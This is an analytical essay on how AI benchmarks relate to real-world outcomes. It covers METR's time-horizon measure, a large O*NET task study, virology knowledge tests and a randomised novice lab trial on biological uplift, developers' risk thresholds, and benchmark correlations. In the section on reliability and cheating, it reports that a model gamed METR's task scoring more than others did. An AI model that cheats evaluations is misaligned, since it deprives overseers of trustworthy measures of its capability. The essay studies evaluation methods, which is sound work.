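An hour of human work has a meaning outside any test. Adding more one-hour tasks should make the estimate of a model's time horizon more precise without changing the scale, and longer tasks can always be added. These advantages depend on longer tasks being harder for AI. Price is another natural unit, but in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, so a "price horizon" in dollars would have been meaningless.

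Treating each doubling of the time horizon as an equal step is also a choice, which counts going from one minute to two as the same amount of progress as going from eight hours to sixteen. Kwa and colleagues have a good practical reason for it, since the horizons fall close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. But each doubling may not make the same difference to an employer or to the risks from AI.

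### Whose hours, and on which tasks

METR gives people and models the same self-contained instructions, so the people it times know little about the project. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a handful of real issues from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. In one case, a maintainer needed five minutes to add simple comments across ten files, a contractor needed 93 minutes, and the models failed every time. If the same ratio held elsewhere, an eight-hour horizon would correspond to about 30 to 90 minutes of an experienced maintainer's work.

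Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for using contrived tasks and for timing a small, biased sample of its peers. METR's own staff provided the times for tasks that take under a minute, and most of the contractors on longer tasks had attended leading universities. Slower people would have taken longer on every task, which would have raised all the horizons. If the bias is similar for short and long tasks, it affects the level of the horizons much more than their growth rate.

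METR's ratings may understate how long its longest tasks take people. The ratings count only successful attempts, and on those tasks more than half of attempts often failed. This leaves out the people who would have needed the most time, so METR may have underestimated how fast models improved. When Kwa and colleagues applied the horizon formula to the human attempts, the people had a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR had paid them for up to eight hours per task. Taken at face value, this would mean o3 had already overtaken them. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low, because the pay scheme encouraged contractors to guess or give up early.

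The tasks are also tidier than most work. A program scores all of them, and none involves another person or agent. A single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 such features. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones, but success rose at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. This suggests the trend may also hold for messier work, but even the messiest tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison provides little evidence about work that needs a human judge. In METR's merge study, having maintainers judge the code lowered horizons much further.

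### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR looked beyond its own tasks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which applies a similar method to nine existing benchmarks.

| Kind of task | 50% horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
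| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful value | Not measured |

A model's time horizon always applies to a particular kind of task. Epoch AI gives the example of visual computer use, which includes clicking through websites and office programs, where a five-hour horizon on METR's tasks could shrink to three minutes. Horizons on other tasks can be much longer than METR's headline figures. Another Epoch AI essay points out that AI can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

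The similar growth rate for computer use is less certain than the table suggests. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, the main test of this skill, so it could not measure how steeply success fell with task length. It assumed the average steepness from its own tasks instead. If the true curve is steeper, the same rise in scores means less growth in hours. On a programming test where METR could check, the assumption made growth look too fast. OSWorld's makers also attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, which better tools might fix quickly. METR calls the individual results noisy and relies more on the overall pattern, in which no domain showed a clear slowdown.

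The method doesn't work well for videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about clips under two minutes and 67.4% about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from that small decline would put its horizon above 1,000 minutes of video, mostly because a longer video doesn't make a question much harder. METR therefore leaves out a benchmark if, for most models, doubling the length of a task raises the odds of failure by less than 28%.

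### Thousands of tasks from O\*NET

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT FutureTech, is the largest test of the link between task length and difficulty. The researchers used GPT-4 to select O\*NET tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. The wider project covers more than 10,000 of these tasks, according to the preliminary version of March 2026, and the July version analyses 6,648.

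The team wrote up to two examples of each task, and five of 41 models answered each example in at most 700 words. People with experience of the job checked that the example was realistic, said how long it would take, and rated the answers from 1 to 9 as a manager would. A 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without edits. Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers reached that level, 49.7% matched an average worker, and 27% were better than that.

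Making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate surprisingly little, from 60% to about 53%. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data and found it four times as steep. METR's curves for single models are steeper still.

How sharply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer affects how workers would experience automation. If it falls sharply, a model can quickly go from failing nearly all tasks of a certain length to completing most of them, which Mertens and colleagues compare to a crashing wave. If it falls only slightly, success rises gradually on short and long tasks alike, like a tide. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from roughly 60% to over 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025.

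Mertens and colleagues checked several explanations for the flat curve. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's set, which includes some that take seconds, hardly changed its slope. Errors in workers' estimates of how long the tasks take would explain the gap only if the typical error were more than fivefold. Mertens and colleagues think the more likely reason is the variety of the work, much of which has no single right answer.

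The study's format may also help explain the flat curve. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, and the model could not open files or question anyone. If a task takes a person several days because the facts are scattered, a prompt that supplies them removes much of that work. The answers were also short enough to read in a few minutes, and a rater could miss errors that would emerge in use. The word limit could instead have hurt models on long tasks, which would make the flat curve more surprising, but 84% of answers were below 600 words. The study is therefore good evidence that models can write usable answers across many occupations, but much weaker evidence that they can carry out projects lasting days.

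A time horizon can also double with only a small gain in success rate. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than most of METR's estimates. But doubling the length of one of their O\*NET tasks raises the odds of failure by only about 8%, so a model at 50% success needs to gain only about two percentage points for its horizon to double. It would need about 15 if success fell with task length at the average rate on METR's tasks. Because length has so little effect on success in the O\*NET tasks, METR would probably reject them as a basis for time horizons.

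The preliminary version put the doubling time at 3.8 months and the yearly rise in success rates at 8 to 11 percentage points. In the July version, the doubling time was more than a quarter shorter, but the yearly rise was if anything slightly slower, at 7.9 to 10 points. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates. If the trend continued, the leading models would complete 88% to 97% of these tasks acceptably by 2030. They describe this projection as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

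### Reliability, long tasks and cheating

Few employers would be satisfied with a success rate of 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% were four to six times shorter, though they doubled about as fast (every 204 days). This gap again depends on the slope of the curve. On the pooled O\*NET curve, the 80% horizon would be more than 100,000 times shorter than the 50% one, another sign that hours are the wrong unit for those tasks. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could greatly change the result.

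METR has few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, the number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. With the new set, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of about 3 to 12 hours, compared with about 2 to 21 hours with the old set.

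The problem gets worse as models improve. Suppose the longest tasks in a set take eight hours and a model completes 80% of them. Its 50% horizon is longer than any task in the set, so it has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. If the odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, the horizon is 32 hours. If they fall by only a third, it is about 86 hours. Small decisions in the analysis also matter more for these models. METR (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in regularisation, a statistical technique that restrains extreme estimates, lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less.

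A few unusual tasks can also distort a result. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, points out that only 14 of the original tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks in the next range up. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and the critique suggests that Claude's developer may have been cautious about teaching it such skills. A company could raise its models' horizons by training them on similar contests, even unintentionally.

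Cheating has caused the largest disagreement over a single model. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. R&D World, a trade publication, reports the results under three rules.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours |
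| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to some 20 months of progress at the rate METR has measured since 2023. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a user, who would not want work that merely exploits a loophole in the scoring. But a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so 11.3 hours could understate its ability. Leaving the attempts out avoids both assumptions, but as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, it also discards data from some of the most informative tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.)

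### Why the growth rate is more reliable than the level

If METR chose unusually easy two-hour tasks, every model's horizon would be too long by a similar factor. This would raise the whole trend line without changing its slope, so Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth rate than in any one model's horizon. The trends are similar for messy tasks and for 80% success, which supports their confidence in the growth rate.

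The growth rate also matters more than the current horizon for most forecasts. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, o1 starts with a horizon of 39 minutes, and a doubling time of 218 days leads to month-long tasks in about 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later. Doubling the doubling time instead would delay it by 4.8 years. Very large errors in the starting horizon still matter. By the same arithmetic, a horizon 100 times shorter, as in some visual computer use, would add about four years.

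The growth rate also depends on the tasks. When METR enlarged its task set, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. On SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days, about half that on their own tasks over a similar period. They suspect that the people who estimated SWE-bench Verified's task lengths underestimated the easiest ones, which made weaker models' horizons too short and the later growth too fast. An error that affected all tasks equally would not have changed the trend.

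Results from 2026 roughly continue the trend. Poleg, who tracks METR's results file, lists doubling times of about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023, with data up to April 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The evidence for rapid growth in software horizons up to 16 hours is strong. Above that, the tasks can show that a model is very capable, but not whether growth is speeding up or slowing down.

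## Biological risk: knowledge tests and a laboratory trial

Researchers can count merged code changes and treated patients, but they cannot responsibly ask volunteers to make a biological weapon. Safety evaluators must therefore measure indirectly whether an AI model makes such a project materially easier. They need to estimate how much further someone would get with the model than with a search engine, textbooks and videos.

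Written questions are the usual substitute because they are safe and quick to run, and for some years they were also informative. A researcher who worked on the laboratory trial described below explains in a piece for METR (2026) that companies could use low scores to help rule out risks while models did worse than experts. As with medical exams, a low score can screen out a model that lacks basic knowledge, but a high score doesn't show that the model would help someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Once models overtook experts in 2025, the tests could no longer help rule out risks, but they didn't show that the models were dangerous either.

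### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known of these tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, made by SecureBio, a non-profit. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes it as 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments, a skill that textbooks teach poorly. About three dozen leading experts each answered part of the test and averaged 22%. The latest models scored 55% to 61% without human help.

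The experts' score looks surprisingly low partly because the marking is all-or-nothing, as on some of the office tests. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. If each question had six independent statements, an expert who judged 78% of statements correctly would score about 22%, and a model that judged 91% correctly would score about 57%. The marking would turn a 13-point gap into one of about 35 points.

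In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave this test and seven others to people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some could use several leading models from mid-2025, while others had only the internet.

| Test | Novices with the internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
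| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate across all the tests, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The results on most of the question tests come from only ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI.

AI access did not help on a long virology design task for which participants had been given the key scientific paper. Those without AI scored 58% and those with it 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the need to search for information, which would suggest that much of AI's benefit on such tasks comes from finding it. (Some models refused to help, and the instructions accidentally left out a required section, so this result is less reliable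 than the others.)

Models working alone often did better than novices using them, as in the Oxford study of medical advice. Even perfect use of AI would only have improved the novices' written answers. Zhang and colleagues describe AI's effect on physical laboratory work as an urgent open question.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that addressed that question. Active Site, a non-profit, ran the trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

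Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. The researchers had chosen these models partly for their high scores on biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test.

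Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks with harmless materials. The tasks represented the skills needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Each task stated a goal but no method, so participants had to work out what to do and which supplies to request. They could try as often as they liked. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

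The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three.

The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% compared with 62.5%), but excluding the others weakens random assignment's protection against bias.

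Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. The share of participants who reached each step was higher in the AI group for all but the final step of assembling DNA. AI therefore seems to have helped people get started and make progress, though it did not clearly help them finish.

### What nine completions can show

Only nine people finished the core tasks. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

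The team had expected many more people to finish. It chose the size of the trial by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, or about 14 and 31 people. Outside experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and about a three-in-four chance of detecting a tripling.

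After seeing the results, the team fitted a statistical model that combined evidence from all five tasks and allowed for differences between participants. The model gives a somewhat more precise estimate because many more people succeeded at individual tasks than at the whole sequence.

| What is estimated | Success with AI relative to the internet alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, direct comparison | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
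| Core sequence, later model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical single task, later model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

(The two upper limits of 2.62 come from different calculations and match by coincidence.)

All three intervals include both a ratio of 1, which means no effect, and a ratio of 2, which means a doubling. For example, if 6.6% of novices would finish with the internet alone, the direct comparison is compatible with about 1.6% to 17% finishing with AI. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI gave novices no help. It does make a very large average effect unlikely for the models of mid-2025. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall trend as positive but not statistically significant.

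The trial also showed that few novices complete these tasks in eight weeks with only the internet, a baseline that experts had disagreed about. Knowing this baseline makes future results with better models easier to interpret. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat after seeing the results.

### Hands-on skill or bad advice

The gap between the test scores and the trial results may exist because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. Experienced biologists can often tell by looking whether cells are healthy, and a written answer may not teach a beginner to do this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. The AI group also considered AI less useful in the eighth week than in the second. If this explanation is right, knowledge tests overstate the risk because they leave out the hardest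 part of the work.

But cell culture, which supposedly depends heavily on tacit knowledge, was easier than the team expected. More than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher. Much of the difficulty was in assembling DNA, which also requires planning that can be done entirely on a computer.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined that planning with colleagues from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. By their last attempt, only 29 of the 60 people in the AI group who had requested materials for the task had a plan that could have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials, and only 12 went on to succeed, so the main obstacle appeared to be hands-on work. But many of the 56 had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones.

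This changes the apparent success rate of the hands-on stage from 12 out of 56 (21%) to 12 out of 29 (41%). Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had an unworkable plan. Some of them might also have failed in the laboratory with a good plan, so the reanalysis cannot show how many failures better advice would have prevented. It does show that models that scored above most experts on a written test often gave novices wrong advice about a problem that could be solved in writing, so the models' weaknesses were not limited to teaching manual skills.

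Part of the explanation may be the same as in the Oxford medical study, where people left out important details and could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models were much less reliable when participants wrote poor prompts.

The trial may also understate how much AI can help people today. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. Participants could not study between sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model spot a problem. However, people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped. A determined group could also include trained biologists, and a trial with novices provides little evidence of how much AI would help them.

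Other features of the trial made the work easier than a real project. The team supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and did not require participants to combine the results into one continuous process. Completing the core sequence therefore does not show that a person could produce a virus independently. These conditions applied to both groups, so their effect on the overall success rate is clearer than their effect on the benefit of AI.

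Lack of practical skill probably held novices back, but bad advice did too, and the models have since improved at giving advice. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience as protection, because they think the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Too few people in either group finished for the trial to confirm or refute this.

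Newer tests are designed to be closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, which can be more ambiguous than the images scientists choose for publication. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests planning, but acknowledges that it does not measure whether AI improves results at the bench. Such tests might have caught some of the planning errors in the trial, but they don't have a novice carry out the plan.

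### How Anthropic combines the evidence

Developers have to decide on safeguards without waiting for better trials. Anthropic publishes its reasoning in system cards, which describe how it tested a new model. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) explains that the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help with biological weapons.

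Some of the evidence at the time came from small uplift studies. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a Claude model whose safeguards had been removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no comparable trial for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Unlike a question test, such a study includes a human user, but it still measures a written plan.

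In 2026 Anthropic used two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel ones. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of one of Anthropic's decisions, describes CB-2 as the point at which a model could replace extremely specialised expertise for a well-resourced team.

Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had not reached CB-2, after using several kinds of evidence. *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the system card, lists these results:

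| Evidence | Result for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | Scores of 0.81 and 0.94 |
| More than a dozen experts probing the model | Median rating of 2 out of 4 for the help it gave |
| People writing a virology protocol with the model | 4.3 critical failures on average, and no complete protocol |
| People planning a catastrophic scenario | No plan that was both much improved by AI and likely to succeed |

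The model scored high on virology tasks, but this did not settle the assessment of its biological risk. Experts thought it saved time but was poor at strategic judgement and at telling workable approaches from unworkable ones. Earlier progress was mixed in the protocol study, where people made 6.6 critical failures with Claude Opus 4.6 but only 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. The difference could be noise, or the newer model may have been worse at this kind of help.

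In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the underlying model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It calls this a "much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. According to MCNAIR, the later decision on Mythos 5.1 again rested mostly on people probing the model.

Anthropic also judges some models by comparing them with others. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. This saves work, but a model that is less capable overall could still be better at one dangerous task.

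Using expert judgement makes sense when every leading model does well on the question tests. But it makes decisions harder to reproduce, because another dozen experts might give different ratings. The company is also judging its own product. The evidence is broader than a single benchmark score, but none of it directly measures whether a dangerous project would succeed.

### The cost of being wrong

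A developer that overestimates the risk may adopt safeguards that delay a release or block legitimate scientific questions. Underestimating the risk could contribute to an outbreak, which is so much worse that a developer may have good reason to take precautions even when harm is unlikely.

Suppose, using invented figures, that safeguards cost society $100 million a year in delays and blocked research, and that a severe outbreak would cost $1 trillion. The safeguards are worth their cost if they reduce the yearly chance of such an outbreak by more than 1 in 10,000. A trial with nine completions cannot rule out a reduction that small.

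This arithmetic alone would justify restrictions on almost any technology that might contribute to a disaster. The decision should also depend on how much a model adds to the risk and how well the safeguards work. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Restrictions would not be justified if they inconvenienced scientists but hardly slowed anyone else down.

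More uplift in a laboratory trial also does not mean an equal rise in risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. This is a judgement, but even a doubling would be serious.

High scores on knowledge tests are therefore a good reason to prepare safeguards and run better studies, but a poor basis for estimating the probability of an attack. METR recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because building them takes months. It also distinguishes between running a model on a company's own servers, where the company can tighten safeguards later, and publishing the model's weights, the numbers that let others run it, which the company cannot take back. Companies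 therefore have more reason to be cautious before publishing weights.

METR proposes laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether the faster tests are still informative. Time is a bigger obstacle than cost. The novice trial took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. It cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a written biology benchmark. By November 2026, no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appeared to have been published.

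## What the cases share, and whether task choice matters when scores rise together

The table compares each of the seven measures with the evidence closest to the outcome people care about. In the last column, "tasks" means the problems in a test, "conditions" means the circumstances in which the AI works, and "scoring" means how graders mark the result.

| Measure | Conclusion people draw | Evidence closer to the outcome | Gap | Main cause |
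|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent benchmarks as a group | AI is improving at work in general | US employment data | Computing supplies 45% of examples but 7.6% of employment; effect on measured progress unknown | Tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | AI can fix most bugs in real projects | Maintainers' reviews | Overstated: about half of passing patches were unacceptable | Scoring |
| GDPval | AI matches professionals at office work | Freelance projects, Epoch AI's own work | Probably overstated: one model scored 78.6% on GDPval and 15.8% on freelance projects | Tasks, conditions and scoring |
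| Medical exams | Chatbots can advise patients | Experiment with 1,298 people | Overstated: models named a relevant condition in 95% of full cases, their users in under 34.5% | Conditions |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | AI has nearly mastered research mathematics | Open problems | Overstated: one model scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and 3% on open problems | Tasks |
| METR's time horizon | AI can do most tasks of a given length | Maintainers' reviews, other kinds of work | Level overstated: 50 minutes fell to 8 under maintainer review; growth rate less affected | Tasks and scoring |
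| Virology Capabilities Test | AI would help a novice produce a virus | Trial with 153 novices | Probably overstated for 2025 models: 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without | Conditions |

In most of these cases, AI looked more capable or more helpful on the benchmark than on measures closer to the real outcome. In the software, medical and biological cases, this is because someone else has to accept, understand or carry out what the model produces, and the benchmark leaves that person out. In mathematics, a proof's correctness doesn't depend on anyone acting on it, so the gap comes mainly from which problems the benchmark makers could include.

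The table can't show how often benchmarks mislead people, because its cases are not a random sample. Researchers have more reason to check a famous score that looks too good than an obscure one that looks about right. Benchmarks can also understate what AI can do. Faulty answer keys lowered scores on physics benchmarks, and the 3% result on open problems poorly predicted what AI would solve within two months.

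Where researchers tracked successive models, results on measures closer to the real-world outcome generally improved along with benchmark scores, which counts in the benchmarks' favour. For example, the best agents completed more freelance projects, and the model with the top FrontierMath score was the only one to solve any of the selected Erdős problems in the official run. There is no comparable evidence yet for medical advice or biology.

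### The case that task choice hardly matters

If a model that does better on one test nearly always does better on the others, any reasonable set of tests will rank models correctly, and the choice of tasks matters little. There is good evidence that scores rise together. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Correlations were nearly as high between tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, as between tests of the same kind.

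Researchers study such patterns with factor analysis, which psychologists developed after noticing that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. It assumes that each score depends partly on a few hidden quantities, called factors, and partly on something specific to that test:

score on a test = loading × factor + the part specific to that test.

A test's loading is how strongly it depends on the factor. With scores in standard units and only one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose a coding test and a science test each have a loading of 0.9, and a test of tact has a loading of 0.3. Coding and science would correlate at 0.81, but each would correlate with tact at only 0.27. Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations, and checks whether one factor can explain the correlations or whether some tests share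 something else. A *general factor* is a single factor that explains most of the variation across many tests.

### Twelve benchmarks, four of them economic

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this method to a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, as it stood on 6 July 2026. Four of the 12 benchmarks resembled paid work: GDPval, a test of tasks in a computer terminal, the customer-service test τ²-Bench and a related banking test. The other eight covered subjects such as science, physics research and following instructions. The main analysis used 96 entries with scores on all 12. (Some models appear more than once because the leaderboard lists different reasoning settings separately.)

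Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlated almost as strongly with the academic ones as with each other. To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu compared each one with what random data of the same size would produce. Of 12 units of variation, the first factor accounted for 9.53, far above the random level of 1.79. The second accounted for 0.91, below its random level of 1.57. Only the first factor met the threshold, so the economic benchmarks had no separate factor of their own.

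Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged 4 to 14, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds a taller child doesn't necessarily know more words. Zhu therefore fitted a trend line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed how far each model scored above or below it. This adjustment also removes real progress, since later models are better, so the results show whether the tests agree about which models are good for their release date.

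After the adjustment, the rule still gave only one factor, but that factor was less dominant. In a three-factor version, the first factor's share of the variation the tests shared fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. With one entry per model, the fall was 24 points.

Zhu also predicted each economic benchmark from the other 11. The average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in the economic scores, and three factors explained 81%. This improvement is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero. It held for linear methods, which add up weighted scores. With tree-based methods, which use a series of yes-or-no splits, the three factors did worse than the average, but those methods also made larger errors overall.

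Three factors also helped predict the eight other benchmarks, so the additional information isn't specific to economic work. The prediction test was somewhat easy, because Zhu could still use the other three economic benchmarks when predicting the fourth. The study gives a good reason to publish the 12 scores separately, but little reason to think that the economic benchmarks measure a separate ability.

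Both analyses compare benchmarks only with one another. No real patient or maintainer takes part in any of the 12 tests, so the correlations cannot show how much involving them would change the results. Zhu acknowledges that the study does not show whether the scores predict performance on independently assessed professional tasks.

### One underlying ability or many separate efforts

High correlations between benchmark scores have at least two possible explanations, and both would produce much the same scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls them "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on many kinds of task, so improving it improves them all. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything.

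The difference matters most for work that nobody tests. If there is one underlying ability, a model that improves at coding and mathematics will probably improve at settling a staffing dispute too. If developers have to train each skill separately, they may neglect any skill that no benchmark measures, which makes gaps in benchmark coverage much more serious.

Epoch found a little evidence for the contingent case. The largest component accounted for about half the variation in its collection of scores, and a second, much weaker one distinguished models that were good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and mathematics. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all versions of Claude, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. But that component was only borderline significant, and some specialisation could coexist with a general ability. Epoch suggests checking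 whether an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for still correlates with the rest. Outsiders would find this hard to do because they don't know what was in the training data.

The number of factors also depends on what researchers include. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that earlier studies found one, two or three, and attributes the disagreement mainly to changes in the models and to benchmark sets that are too narrow. A set of mostly coding and mathematics tests may therefore show a strong general factor partly because it leaves out tests whose scores would not rise and fall with the rest.

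### The Epoch Capabilities Index

High correlations are also useful, because they allow researchers to compare models that have never taken the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates one capability number *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and steepness α for each benchmark, from the equation

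score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose two benchmarks each have a steepness of 1, and one model scores 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. On this curve, a score of 88% means the model's capability is two units above the benchmark's difficulty, and 27% means it is one unit below, so the hard benchmark is three units harder. Because that model's scores link the two benchmarks, we can also compare models that took different tests. If an old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark and a new one scores 50% on the hard benchmark, the new model is three units more capable.

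Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. A model needs at least four benchmark scores to be included, and Epoch scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Since new benchmarks can replace saturated ones, the index can track progress for much longer than any single test.

Combining benchmarks also seems to make them more informative. Ho and colleagues used their capability estimates to predict the logarithm of METR's time horizons, fitting the relationship on about 60% of the models and checking it on the rest. The estimates explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. This is good evidence that the estimates measure something broader than any one test. But METR's tasks are also self-contained and automatically scored, so the result doesn't show that the estimates predict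 performance on work that lacks these features.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model. Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and lower on a test involving images. Epoch AI also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and that a specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very good in its field. Including many tests limits the damage from one faulty test, such as SWE-bench Verified, which is still in the index, but gives much less protection against a weakness that most of the tests share.

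A benchmark score could support four judgements: which model is better, how capable a model is, how fast capabilities are growing, and what effect AI will have. High correlations between benchmarks support the first much more than the other three.

### Which model is better

The objection is strongest here, but if scores follow a roughly normal distribution, even two tests with a correlation of 0.79 would put about one in five pairs of models in a different order. Most of these disagreements would be between models with similar scores. At a correlation of 0.5, the tests would disagree on about a third of pairs.

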